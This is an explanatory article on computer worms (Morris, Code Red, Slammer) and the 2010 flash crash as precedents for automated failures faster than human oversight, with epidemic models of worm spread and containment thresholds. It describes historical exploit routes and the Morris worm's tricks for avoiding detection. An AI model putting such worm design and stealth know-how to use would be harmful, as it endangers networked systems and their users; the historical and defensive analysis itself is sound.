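# Computer worms and algorithmic trading crashes as precedents for failures faster than human oversight

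## What is a machine-speed failure, and why are worms and trading crashes compared with AI?

A machine-speed failure is a failure of automated systems that does most of its damage before the people responsible can act. The best-documented examples are computer worms and trading crashes. Worms are programs that copy themselves between machines over a network without a person's help. Famous examples are the Morris worm of 1988, Slammer in 2003 and WannaCry in 2017. Trading crashes happen on electronic markets, and the standard example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in under half an hour. The programs involved were simple by the standards of modern artificial intelligence, but writers on AI risk cite these failures because the damage happened faster than people could act to limit it.

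A failure is too fast for human oversight if the damage finishes before the response begins to work. Ten minutes is a long time for a computer but a short time for a committee. To respond, people have to notice that something is wrong, work out roughly what it is, decide what to do, have the means to do it, and wait for the measure to take effect. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-run future) compares this to the stopping distance of a car. The car covers some ground before the driver touches the brake, so even perfect brakes do not help a driver who sees the obstacle too late.

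A fairly slow failure can still count as a machine-speed failure. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on how AI developers should handle incidents, mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. An hour is enough time to switch off a faulty program, but only if someone knows which program it is.

### Worms, vulnerabilities and patches

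Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, define a worm as a program that spreads itself across a network by exploiting flaws in widely used services. A virus, in their usage, infects files that don't otherwise move, so it needs a user's help to spread and tends to spread more slowly. They acknowledge that the distinction is blurry. A worm's speed depends largely on how each new copy starts running. Email worms such as Melissa and Iloveyou depended on a person opening an attachment. Others started when a user logged in or restarted the machine, or got in through scheduled jobs such as automatic updates. The fastest worms attacked services that were already running and connected to the network, so they could spread without any human action.

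This last kind of worm needs a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker into software. Slammer used a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program. In a buffer overflow, a program copies incoming data into a stretch of memory too small to hold it. The surplus spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can get the computer to run it as instructions. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that a single 404-byte message was enough to infect a machine. Each infected machine then sent the same message to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed.

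A patch is an update that repairs a vulnerability, but it protects only the computers whose owners install it. David Litchfield, a security researcher, found the SQL Server flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. The worm still infected at least 75,000 machines in late January 2003.

Neither Morris nor Slammer carried a working payload (code that does something other than spread). The harm came from the load they created. Slammer's traffic cut whole sites off from the internet, knocked out part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and hit data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

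### Order books, liquidity and high-frequency traders

On an electronic market, computers match buyers with sellers. For each share or contract, the exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet taken up. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which buy orders run from the highest price down, sell orders run from the lowest price up, and the earliest order goes first at any given price. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest a seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A limit order names a price and waits, while a market order trades immediately against the best orders waiting on the other side.

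A large order gets worse prices as it fills, and *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example with Microsoft shares. The bid is $24.062 and the ask is $24.069 when an order arrives to buy 2,000 shares for up to $24.08 each. The exchange fills it from the cheapest sell order upwards, at each seller's own price, and after 1,700 shares no sellers are left at $24.08 or below. The order for the remaining 300 shares becomes the new best bid, at $24.08, and the ask is now $24.09, about two cents higher than before. With fewer sellers, the same order would have pushed the ask up further.

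Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) describes traders who post limit orders as providing liquidity and traders who send market orders as consuming it. Providers can also cancel their waiting orders, so liquidity may disappear without a trade.

A market can have high volume, meaning a lot of trading, but little liquidity. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, found this in the 2010 crash when they studied the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. According to FIA, a futures industry trade body that relayed the findings, E-mini volume in the half hour around the crash was ten times its average, while the spread widened and the buy side of the order book thinned out, leaving little to trade against.

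High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. The term has no precise legal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*. These firms commonly buy from one party and sell to another moments later for a small margin, which provides liquidity as long as the firm is willing to hold what it has bought. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trade-press account of the official findings, the fast traders absorbed a large seller's orders for nine minutes, then became unwilling to hold what they had bought and spent the next three minutes aggressively selling it.

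These firms compete mainly on speed. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) mentions a new transatlantic cable meant to save 5 milliseconds in communication between American and British traders, and a chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds.

### Three human response times

"Faster than people can react" covers at least three different claims, depending on which people and what sort of reaction.

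Johnson and colleagues report that in many areas of life, the quickest a person can notice a danger and physically act on it is about one second, and that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. Responding to a falling price takes longer, because it is a much vaguer signal than checkmate and the person who sees it still has to decide whether it means anything.

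A system's operator, such as a network administrator, a trading desk or an exchange official, takes minutes to hours to make a decision. For example, many sites had set their equipment to discard the Slammer worm's messages within an hour, which Moore and colleagues considered a quick response.

Institutions take months to years to change their rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, was already looking into high-frequency trading when the flash crash happened on 6 May 2010. Its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), published that January, asked for public comment by 21 April, fifteen days before the crash. Regulators then took until the end of September just to establish what had happened, judging by the release dates on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

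All three classic cases unfolded more slowly than a human reflex, but Slammer still spread too fast for operators to stop it. It infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Filtering relieved the networks, but it began long after almost every vulnerable machine had been infected.

The flash crash is harder to classify. In its steepest stretch, the Dow Jones share index lost a further 5.49 percent in about five minutes, according to Senate testimony by Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC. Five minutes is long enough for one trader to sell or to switch off a program, and Johnson and colleagues describe the crash as the product of a mixture of people and machines. But they also note that no one controls a financial market in real time. So although individuals had time to act, the crash was too fast for anyone to make a decision for the market as a whole.

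The Morris worm was slower still. It spread over hours, and administrators were analysing it while it was still spreading. It did spread faster than institutions could respond, because in 1988 no organisation was responsible for coordinating a response across the internet.

Institutions are too slow to respond during any of these failures, since no regulator rewrites its rules overnight, but between failures people can install patches or write rules for machines to carry out later. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange already had such a rule in its trading system. It automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds when a fall in price threatened to cause further falls, and prices in the contract steadied after that pause, according to the official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

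Some failures are faster than a reflex, but so far only on a smaller scale or in theory. Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 abrupt moves in individual share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues calculated by simulation that a worm with a list of targets prepared in advance could finish spreading in about half a second, though nobody has released such a worm at that scale.

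### The argument about AI, and what a warning shot is

People who compare worms and trading crashes with AI cite them as evidence that automated damage can finish before anyone reacts. They argue that AI systems will probably act much faster than the people whose work they take over, and that companies and governments are putting these systems in charge of more things that matter. A failure might therefore leave no time between the first sign of trouble and a catastrophe. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI risk, gives a more general version, in which advancing AI may bring very rapid changes. Faster changes weaken people's control, according to this argument, because people need time to make choices that are better than random. Events could become so fast that people play a negligible part in them, and a future that people are not continuously involved in choosing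 is likely to be bad by their own standards.

The flash crash is the most common example, and writers use it to make different points. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents it as a small-scale case of a cascade, a failure that passes from one system to the next faster than people can respond. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) cites it, along with the 2007–08 financial crisis and a 1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm, as evidence that systems become unstable when their parts act faster and depend more closely on one another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use it as a case study of what can go wrong when many automated agents interact, but say that fast traders contributed to the crash rather than causing it.

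Some accounts of these events are imprecise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says "human intervention" restored stability in 2010, but the exchange's automatic pause interrupted the fall in the E-mini. This error matters in an argument about whether people can step in.

The argument also uses the idea of a warning shot, which is a limited failure that shows a danger clearly and early enough to prompt action against a worse one. The topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines the term more narrowly, as a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by raising concern about future catastrophes. It calls anything that raises concern, catastrophe or not, a "warning sign". A "fire alarm" is a sign that makes the danger common knowledge, so that everyone knows that everyone else knows. No worm or trading crash has met the narrower definition of a warning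 shot, so the looser one is more useful here.

Even in the looser sense, an event becomes a warning shot only if people draw the right conclusion from it. One observer may see a failure as a sign of something worse, while another sees the same failure as a bug that has since been fixed. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the same forum, stresses that a visible failure can turn an abstract fear into a concern that policymakers regard as reasonable.

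### Event speed and development speed

"AI is too fast" can refer to event speed, which is how quickly a failure unfolds, or to development speed, which is how quickly the technology changes. In its list of versions of the argument, AI Impacts has separate entries for AI systems that act faster than people and AI systems that arrive faster than earlier technologies.

The sudden failures in the historical cases followed years of gradual change. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that the market collapsed in minutes in 2010, after a move to automated high-frequency trading that had taken years. The paper concludes that a gradual spread of automation can lead to a sudden disaster without a sudden leap in technology. Worms also developed gradually, with fourteen years between Morris and Slammer. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare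 Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) predicted worms that would spread too fast for any human response, and Slammer did so the following year.

People who had no chance to act during a failure may still have years to act on its warning before a worse one, but they may not have that long if the technology is changing quickly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this point about AI in 2021, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes. He wrote that if very little calendar time separates the first significant warning shots from highly capable AI agents, the evidence has less time to reach researchers and decision-makers.

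## How did the Morris worm spread in 1988, and what did the response create?

The Morris worm was the first program to spread by itself across the internet and disrupt it on a large scale. Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released it on the evening of 2 November 1988. It reached most of the major American research centres overnight, and university programmers needed about two days to clear it from most sites. Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who helped fight the worm, published a technical analysis, *The Internet Worm Program*, the same month. His 2003 paper, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, gives a detailed chronology and a pessimistic assessment of what followed.

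### Four ways in

The internet of 1988 connected roughly 60,000 computers, mainly at universities and government laboratories. The worm ran only on Sun-3 and VAX machines that used versions of Berkeley Unix, an operating system from the University of California, Berkeley.

One way the worm spread was through sendmail, the program that delivered electronic mail. Sendmail had a debugging option that let a sender address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and the receiving machine would run them. According to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), a paper by two members of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, several people had already told Berkeley that this option was on by default, but the next release still had it on.

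The worm also attacked fingerd, a program that answered queries about a machine's users, with a buffer overflow that put 536 bytes into a space meant for 512. A third method was guessing passwords, starting with variations on the user's name, then a list of 432 words, then the machine's spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that more than half their passwords were guessed this way. The last method, which needed no flaw, was to follow the lists of trusted machines that users and administrators kept so that they could move between computers without typing a password.

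Whichever method worked, the target machine received a 99-line program, compiled it and ran it. That program fetched the rest of the worm from the attacking machine.

### One copy in seven

Morris had designed the worm to avoid notice. It ran under the name of an ordinary Unix command interpreter, deleted its own files, and replaced itself with a fresh process every few minutes so that no process used a suspicious amount of computing time.

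To go unnoticed, a worm also has to avoid running many copies of itself on the same machine. Each new copy looked for another already running there, and if it found one, the two picked at random which would quit. But one copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped this check and never quit. Spafford suggests that Morris may have included this exception to defeat anyone who set up a fake worm to make the real ones shut down.

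The rule applied to each copy rather than to each machine, so permanent copies accumulated. If 70 copies arrived at one computer overnight, ten on average would stay for good. Each of those would keep attacking other computers, which sent more copies back.

Spafford thinks this rule was probably the main cause of the overload. Eichin and Rochlis emphasize bugs in the check itself more. When several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, most of them became immune to later checks. On a slow machine the check could time out, so overload led to more overload. Even a copy that lost the coin toss kept running until it had collected its targets and tried a round of passwords. Both explanations come from reading the code, and they are compatible.

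At the University of Utah, a standard measure of how many processes were waiting to run, normally below 10, reached 100 within about an hour of infection. Princeton's main machine crashed when the same measure reached 68.

People detected the worm early mainly because of Morris's mistakes. Eichin and Rochlis call the faulty check critical to the worm's ultimate "failure", because it overloaded machines and people noticed. Computer experts told the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, that a slightly better version could have gone undetected for weeks while it altered files (GAO, *Computer Security*, 1989).

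### From Wednesday evening to Friday evening

According to Spafford's chronology, which uses Eastern time, the worm was running at Cornell at about 5 p.m. and on a public-access machine at MIT an hour later. *The Morris Worm*, the FBI's thirtieth-anniversary account, puts the release at about 8:30 p.m. Staff at Stanford noticed the worm at 9 p.m., which was four hours after its release by the first account but only thirty minutes by the second. The earlier time looks more likely, since both Spafford and the official post-mortem report that an infected machine in Pittsburgh attacked one at the RAND Corporation at 6:30 p.m.

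The worm entered Berkeley's gateway machine at 10:04 p.m., and staff members Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley soon noticed the unusual load. By 11:40, researchers there had identified two of the ways it got in and were shutting down network services. At 2:38 a.m., Peter Yee of Berkeley posted a warning to a mailing list: "We are under attack." Clifford Stoll at Harvard estimated that roughly 1,000 machines were infected at around 4 a.m. By then, the worm had congested the network so badly that its own spread was slowing.

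Keith Bostic of Berkeley mailed out a patch for sendmail at 5:54 a.m. on Thursday, about 13 hours after the worm's release, but it did not fix fingerd, which the worm also attacked. Edward Wang, also at Berkeley, worked out the fingerd attack at 8:07, but the colleagues he wrote to did not read his message for more than 12 hours. That afternoon, staff at Purdue found that the worm was reinfecting machines they had already patched. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for over 12 hours that the sendmail patch was not enough, but had not publicised this.

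Bostic sent patches for both holes at 7:19 p.m., but the network garbled them, and many sites received nothing usable until Friday. At 9:20 p.m. Purdue confirmed a much cruder defence. The worm had to create a file called "sh" in a particular temporary directory, and it failed if a directory with that name already existed there. An administrator could create that directory with one command, without changing the system's software.

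Teams at MIT and Berkeley finished translating the worm back into readable code on Friday morning. Stoll considered the worm mostly gone by 6 p.m., 49 hours after its release. Stray copies kept trying to infect machines until early December.

### Why the fixes travelled slowly

Morris could not stop the worm either, because he had not built in a kill switch, a way to stop the program at once. He telephoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous message at 3:34 a.m. with three instructions for stopping the worm. The congestion delayed the message, which took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles from Harvard according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Recipients might not have trusted the message even if it had arrived promptly, because it was anonymous and Sudduth had added that he hoped the whole thing was a hoax.

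Many sites made the delays worse by disconnecting. When administrators realised that the worm was arriving through the mail program, they switched off mail. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. Switching off mail delayed some critical messages by as much as twenty hours, and the worm could still spread within the isolated sites by its other routes. A warning that Spafford forwarded at 8:18 on Thursday morning did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m.

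Disconnecting worked better for sites with another way to get news. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) reports that staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began cutting network connections before dawn, stayed in touch with Berkeley by telephone and handed employees a memo at the gates. They had patched their computers by noon, California time. Los Alamos, another government laboratory, had no Unix expert on site. Its researchers received contradictory advice, did not see the first patch until Thursday evening, and struggled to work out who had written it and whether it was reliable.

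The Defense Communications Agency monitored Milnet, the military's unclassified part of the internet, but the worm looked like routine activity to its operators. They learned of it from telephone calls early on Thursday. The agency cut the mail links between Milnet and the research network Arpanet at 11:30 a.m., more than 18 hours after the worm first ran.

The volunteers who stopped the worm mostly knew one another, and they were lucky that several experts on Berkeley Unix were in town for a workshop that week.

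### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

GAO found that nobody had made an official count of the machines the worm infected, partly because no organisation was responsible for one. Most accounts put the number at about 6,000, a tenth of the internet. This press figure reportedly began with an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at MIT, which someone then applied to all 60,000 machines on the internet. GAO pointed out that other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable Suns and VAXes as MIT, so MIT's infection rate could not simply be applied to them.

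A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated that the worm infected between 1,000 and 3,000 machines. Spafford gives 3,000 to 6,000, and Seeley (1989), in *A Tour of the Worm*, says only "hundreds or thousands". It is safe to say that the worm infected thousands of machines, but the figure of "10 percent of the internet" is an extrapolation from one campus. The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher's range was $100,000 to $10 million, while Zalud (1989), in the trade article *Viruses*, gives $96 million.

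### The founding of CERT

On 8 November, six days after the worm's release, more than 75 researchers and officials met at the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency. They agreed unanimously on eleven recommendations, which largely addressed what had gone wrong. They called for a coordination centre that people could reach at any hour, a team of specialists on call, and a bank of telephone lines to broadcast news and patches if the network went down. They also wanted a way to authenticate patches, because administrators had been unable to tell whether a fix was genuine or malicious.

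The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created Arpanet, acted first. Two of its computer scientists, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, had checked and shared fixes during the outbreak. They wrote to the agency's head proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November, DARPA deputy director Craig Fields ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and they agreed to set up the team at the institute, according to Claims Journal (2015). DARPA announced it in December as the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), later the CERT Coordination Center.

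Spafford instead writes that a separate break-in on Milnet on 29 November, so soon after the worm, prompted DARPA to found CERT. But GAO also dates the founding to mid-November, so the break-in can at most have sped up the process.

CERT had five people and more than 100 outside specialists on call, according to GAO. DARPA (1988) explained in its announcement that no single organisation could keep enough in-house expertise for so many kinds of system. The centre would therefore put experts in touch with one another, with affected users and with the authorities, and collect information about vulnerabilities and their fixes. CERT had no power to give orders, so much of its early work was building relationships with software vendors, user groups and agencies such as the FBI, and earning enough credibility for people to follow its advice. Richard Pethia, the centre's longtime director, later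 told Communications of the ACM that it had secure channels to about 800 software developers.

DARPA meant CERT to be a prototype for other teams. The Department of Energy began setting up its own centre at Livermore in February 1989, and in 1990 the teams formed an international body, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), to share information. FIRST later had 313 member teams in 68 countries, according to Communications of the ACM. Scherlis thought having many teams was better than having one large team, which he believed nobody would have trusted enough.

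In a June 1989 report, GAO welcomed CERT but also recommended a group drawn from the federal agencies that funded the internet's research networks. This group would set security policy for the whole internet and coordinate the new response teams.

### Hours and minutes

The 1988 timeline gives a rough idea of how much a coordination centre could have helped. By 8:07 on Thursday morning, people at Berkeley understood the holes in both sendmail and fingerd. Patches for both did not go out until 11 hours later, and many sites waited until Friday for a usable copy. A centre with a telephone list, and a reputation that made people trust its patches, could have saved much of that time. It would have done less to prevent initial infections, because thousands of machines already had the worm by early Thursday morning, according to GAO. It would mostly have sped up the clean-up and reduced reinfections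 and confusion at places like Los Alamos.

A centre has no time to do even this when a failure lasts only minutes. The staff at Berkeley, who knew the software as well as anyone, took about an hour and a half from the first intrusion to identify two of the ways in, far longer than Slammer's ten minutes. A centre can still help with the clean-up, but to reduce the number of infections it has to act beforehand, mainly by getting people to install patches.

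Getting every vulnerable machine patched was already difficult in 1988. In October, Berkeley published a patch for a hole in its file-transfer program. In November and December, intruders used the same hole to get into machines at Livermore and at Mitre, a research corporation. Mitre had patched many of its computers but missed the one the intruders found, and Livermore was still waiting for one of its vendors to supply a patch. An adviser with no authority could have reminded Mitre and pressed the vendor, but could not have made either act.

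In 2003, Spafford wrote that incident response had not much improved in fifteen years. He said that CERT announced flaws and fixes weeks or months after the mailing lists did, if at all, and seemed to have played little part in the response to several recent worms. The programming errors that Morris had exploited were still common, and he argued that many people working together respond better than a single centre. Spafford was well placed to judge, having run one of the main mailing lists during the outbreak, but he is only one critic and offers no measurements of CERT's performance. *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), a blog post from CERIAS, Purdue's security research centre, makes a similar complaint that some organisations still refuse to disclose break-ins and that what others share is often late or incomplete.

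CERT has moved towards prevention. Communications of the ACM reports that CERT still handles some emergencies but now concentrates on research and on preparing people before an attack, while federal agencies do much of the front-line work.

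## How fast can a worm spread, and how soon must a defence act?

A worm that attacks randomly chosen addresses spreads like an epidemic. Its speed depends mainly on how many new machines each infected machine finds per hour while many are still uninfected. That rate was about 1.8 for Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, and about 420 for Slammer, eighteen months later. A defence that covered the whole internet would have had about two hours to act before a worm at Code Red's pace spread out of control, and about two minutes at Slammer's.

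### Code Red

eEye Digital Security, a security company, announced the flaw that Code Red used on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared in mid-July and did little damage. Because of a mistake in its random number generator, every copy worked through the same addresses in the same order, so new copies mostly attacked machines that earlier copies had already tried.

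A corrected version of the worm appeared on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red* (2002), counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours, with about 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to flood the White House website with traffic from the 20th of the month instead.

The worm kept running on machines with wrong clocks, and it began spreading again on 1 August. During August, the number of active infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening. Moore and colleagues suspect that many of the machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. They found that counting addresses can badly overstate an outbreak, because many internet providers keep reassigning addresses. They saw two million infected addresses in two weeks, but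 never more than about 143,000 in any ten-minute period.

### The logistic model

Stuart Staniford, who ran the security company Silicon Defense, modelled the July outbreak the same night. He posted *Code-Red: An analytic model of its spread* (Staniford, 2001) to a security mailing list less than eight hours after the worm stopped, and called the model "late night, hasty math". The following year he published a fuller version with Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*.

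Suppose that N machines are vulnerable and a fraction *a* of them already have the worm, so that N*a* machines are spreading it. At the start, each of them finds K new victims an hour. Later, a fraction *a* of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm, so it infects only K(1 − *a*) an hour. The number of new infections in a short time d*t* is therefore

N d*a* = (N*a*) × K(1 − *a*) × d*t*

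Dividing both sides by N and d*t* gives

d*a*/d*t* = K*a*(1 − *a*)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes how a disease spreads through a population that mixes at random. Its solution is

*a* = e^(K(*t* − T)) / (1 + e^(K(*t* − T)))

where T is the moment when half the vulnerable machines have the worm. On a graph this is an S-shaped curve. Well before T, infections grow exponentially and double every (ln 2)/K, or about 0.69/K. After T, growth slows because most attacks that reach a vulnerable machine find the worm already there.

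K depends on how fast each copy sends out probes (attempts to infect an address) and how many of those addresses belong to vulnerable machines. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), write this as

K = *r*N / 2^32

where *r* is the number of probes each infected machine sends per unit of time and 2^32, about 4.3 billion, is the number of possible internet addresses at the time. A worm therefore spreads twice as fast if it probes twice as fast, or if twice as many machines are vulnerable.

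The model assumes that every infected machine spreads the worm equally fast and that any machine can reach any other, and it ignores patching during the outbreak, but it still fits Code Red well. Staniford had hourly counts of the probes that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. They rose from 16,819 to 36,589, 116,083 and 295,348 in successive hours, then levelled off at a little over 500,000. With a steady background of about 13,000 unrelated probes included, the model matches these counts when K is 1.8 an hour, which means infections multiply about sixfold each hour.

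Staniford also inferred from the fit that someone had released a new version of the worm that morning, because growth would have been slow and linear if every copy had been using the same list of addresses. Researchers later confirmed this by disassembling the code. When the worm returned on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues found that K was only about 0.7. Since the code was the same, they concluded that a little less than 40 percent as many machines were vulnerable as in July.

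Staniford (2001) reported in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* that he could estimate the rate of spread that day before the worm showed any sign of running out of targets. With a worm as slow as Code Red, such an estimate arrives early enough to be useful.

### A doubling time of 23 or 37 minutes

A growth rate K of 1.8 per hour gives a doubling time of 0.69/1.8 hours, or about 23 minutes. But Moore, Paxson and colleagues put Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*.

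They do not explain the figure, but it looks like a different quantity mislabelled as a doubling time. They estimate that each machine infected with Slammer initially found about 7 others a minute (the rate K), and call this "equivalent" to a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Sixty seconds divided by 7 is about 8.6 seconds, but this is 1/K, the time in which infections grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. They double in (ln 2)/K, about 6 seconds. The same mistake would account for the Code Red figure. In another mailing-list post, *Re: CodeRed Activity*, Staniford (2001) put the July rate at between 1.6 and 1.8 an hour, and 60 minutes divided by 1.6 is 37.5 minutes. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004), Staniford and colleagues, including three other Slammer researchers, call the 8.5 seconds a "time constant", the correct name for 1/K.

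If this explanation is right, both worms spread somewhat faster than the usual figures suggest. The comparison between them hardly changes, because both figures are too long by the same factor.

### Slammer

Slammer began spreading slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, about half past midnight on the American east coast. Within about three minutes, infected machines were sending more than 55 million probes a second in total, and within ten minutes the worm had reached over 90 percent of the vulnerable machines. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) announced their analysis to network operators before the end of the month.

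The best record of the first minutes comes from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, which logged every packet (unit of data) that arrived. No legitimate traffic should have gone there, and the researchers knew how many addresses the network covered, so they could use its logs to estimate the worm's spread across the whole internet. The recording failed temporarily after two minutes and 40 seconds, but by then the fastest growth was nearly over.

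The usual figure of at least 75,000 Slammer infections comes from the 74,856 infected addresses that monitors recorded in the first half hour. Slammer's random number generator was faulty, so each copy cycled through only part of the internet's addresses, and some copies never probed a monitored network. This made infected machines harder to count but did not slow the worm, because different copies covered different parts. Stefan Savage, one of the Slammer researchers, gives about 100,000 infections as a conservative estimate in lecture slides.

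### Why Slammer was faster than Code Red

Both worms tried random addresses, but Code Red had to wait for a reply or a timeout on each attempt. It used TCP, a protocol in which two machines set up a connection before exchanging data. Code Red made many attempts in parallel, but an infected machine still sent only about 11 probes a second. Engineers call such a program latency-limited, because the delay in getting replies sets its speed.

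Slammer used UDP, a protocol that sends data without setting up a connection. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, compared with about 4,000 bytes for Code Red. An infected machine could send the worm to one address after another without waiting for replies, so only its processor and bandwidth limited the rate. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, the journal version of the analysis, reports that infected machines averaged about 4,000 probes a second early in the outbreak, and that one machine reached 26,000.

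An average Slammer machine sent probes about 360 times as fast as a Code Red machine. Slammer had only about a fifth as many vulnerable machines to find, so its overall speed advantage was about 75 times, which Moore and colleagues describe as nearly two orders of magnitude.

The formula for K gives a rough check on these measurements:

K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.07 infections a second

This rate of about 4 infections a minute implies a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the published 8.5, but it is well short of the 7 a minute that the researchers estimated. A larger vulnerable population could explain much of the gap, since 75,000 is a minimum. A higher probe rate would also narrow it. Staniford and colleagues found an average of 4,700 packets a second in a sample of 46 infected machines, though these were at only two sites, which probably had better connections than most.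 With 100,000 vulnerable machines and that probe rate, K would be about 6.6 a minute. The same calculation for Code Red gives about 3.3 an hour instead of 1.8, so the formula seems to be accurate to within about a factor of two.

Slammer probed so fast that its own traffic slowed it down. If 75,000 machines had each kept up 4,000 probes a second, the total would have been 300 million a second, more than five times the recorded peak. Copies at the same site competed for the same connection, and some networks failed under the load. The logistic curve fits the data closely up to that point, where the probe rate abruptly levels off.

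Moore and colleagues warn against treating this speed as peculiar to one database flaw. They also point out that less popular software had become a target. A worm that can reach 75,000 vulnerable machines in ten minutes could reach 20,000 in under an hour, although people used to assume that a worm would struggle to find so few machines scattered across the internet.

### What a minute's delay costs

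While a worm is growing exponentially, every delay multiplies the number of infections. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, a 60-second delay allows about seven doublings:

2^(60/8.5) ≈ 130

If a defence that could have stopped Slammer at 100 infected machines had acted a minute later, it would have faced about 13,000. The multiplier depends heavily on the doubling time. It is about 65 with the ten-second figure from the check above, and over 1,000 if infections doubled every six seconds. For Code Red, a one-minute delay would have meant about 3 percent more infections.

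Many sites set up filters within an hour of Slammer's release, which relieved the congestion but came too late to limit the spread. An hour is about the best anyone could expect, because Slammer was unusually easy to block. Its packets were easy to recognise and all went to port 1434, a numbered channel that few critical services used. If the worm had attacked a web server or the system that looks up internet names, a similar block could have caused more disruption than the worm itself.

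The congestion made Slammer obvious. Moore and colleagues consider a worm that instead stops probing after ten minutes and lies dormant. They think people would need hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never find many of the infected machines. They conclude that defences must be automatic, because administrators cannot respond in time to a worm this fast.

### The thresholds in *Internet Quarantine*

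*Internet Quarantine*, already awaiting publication when the Slammer analysis came out, examines what an automatic defence would have to achieve. It considers three ways to fight a worm: prevention (having fewer vulnerable machines), treatment (patching and cleaning machines during the outbreak) and containment (blocking the worm's traffic). Moore and colleagues expect vulnerabilities to persist, and they think treatment is too slow, since after Code Red it took sixteen days for most affected machines to get the patch. They think containment is more promising because a program can recognise and block a worm's traffic before anyone has worked out how the worm functions or written a patch.

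They describe any containment system by three parameters. The first is reaction time, which runs from the start of the malicious activity until the defence takes effect, including the time needed to detect the activity and tell every participant. The second is the containment method. With address blacklisting, participants block all traffic from machines known to be infected. With content filtering, they block any packet that contains a known fragment of the worm. The third is deployment, meaning which parts of the internet use the system.

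To find the thresholds, the researchers simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes a second from each infected one. They ran each case at least 100 times and used the 95th percentile instead of the average, because a few lucky early hits can greatly speed up a worm's spread. After four hours with no defence, the simulated worm had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines on average, but about 80 percent at the 95th percentile.

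The simulations first assumed that every machine on the internet takes part and gets the news at the same moment. The longest reaction times that still contained the worm were:

| Probes per second from each infected machine | Aim after 24 hours | Address blacklisting | Content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (like Code Red) | at most 1% infected | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | at most 10% infected | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
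| 1,000 | containment | not stated | 2 minutes |

The 20-minute limit for blacklisting follows from the formula for K. In this simulation, an infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to find its first victim. If the defence blocks each infected machine sooner than that, each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average, and the outbreak dies out. If it is slower, the worm keeps spreading until it reaches every vulnerable machine.

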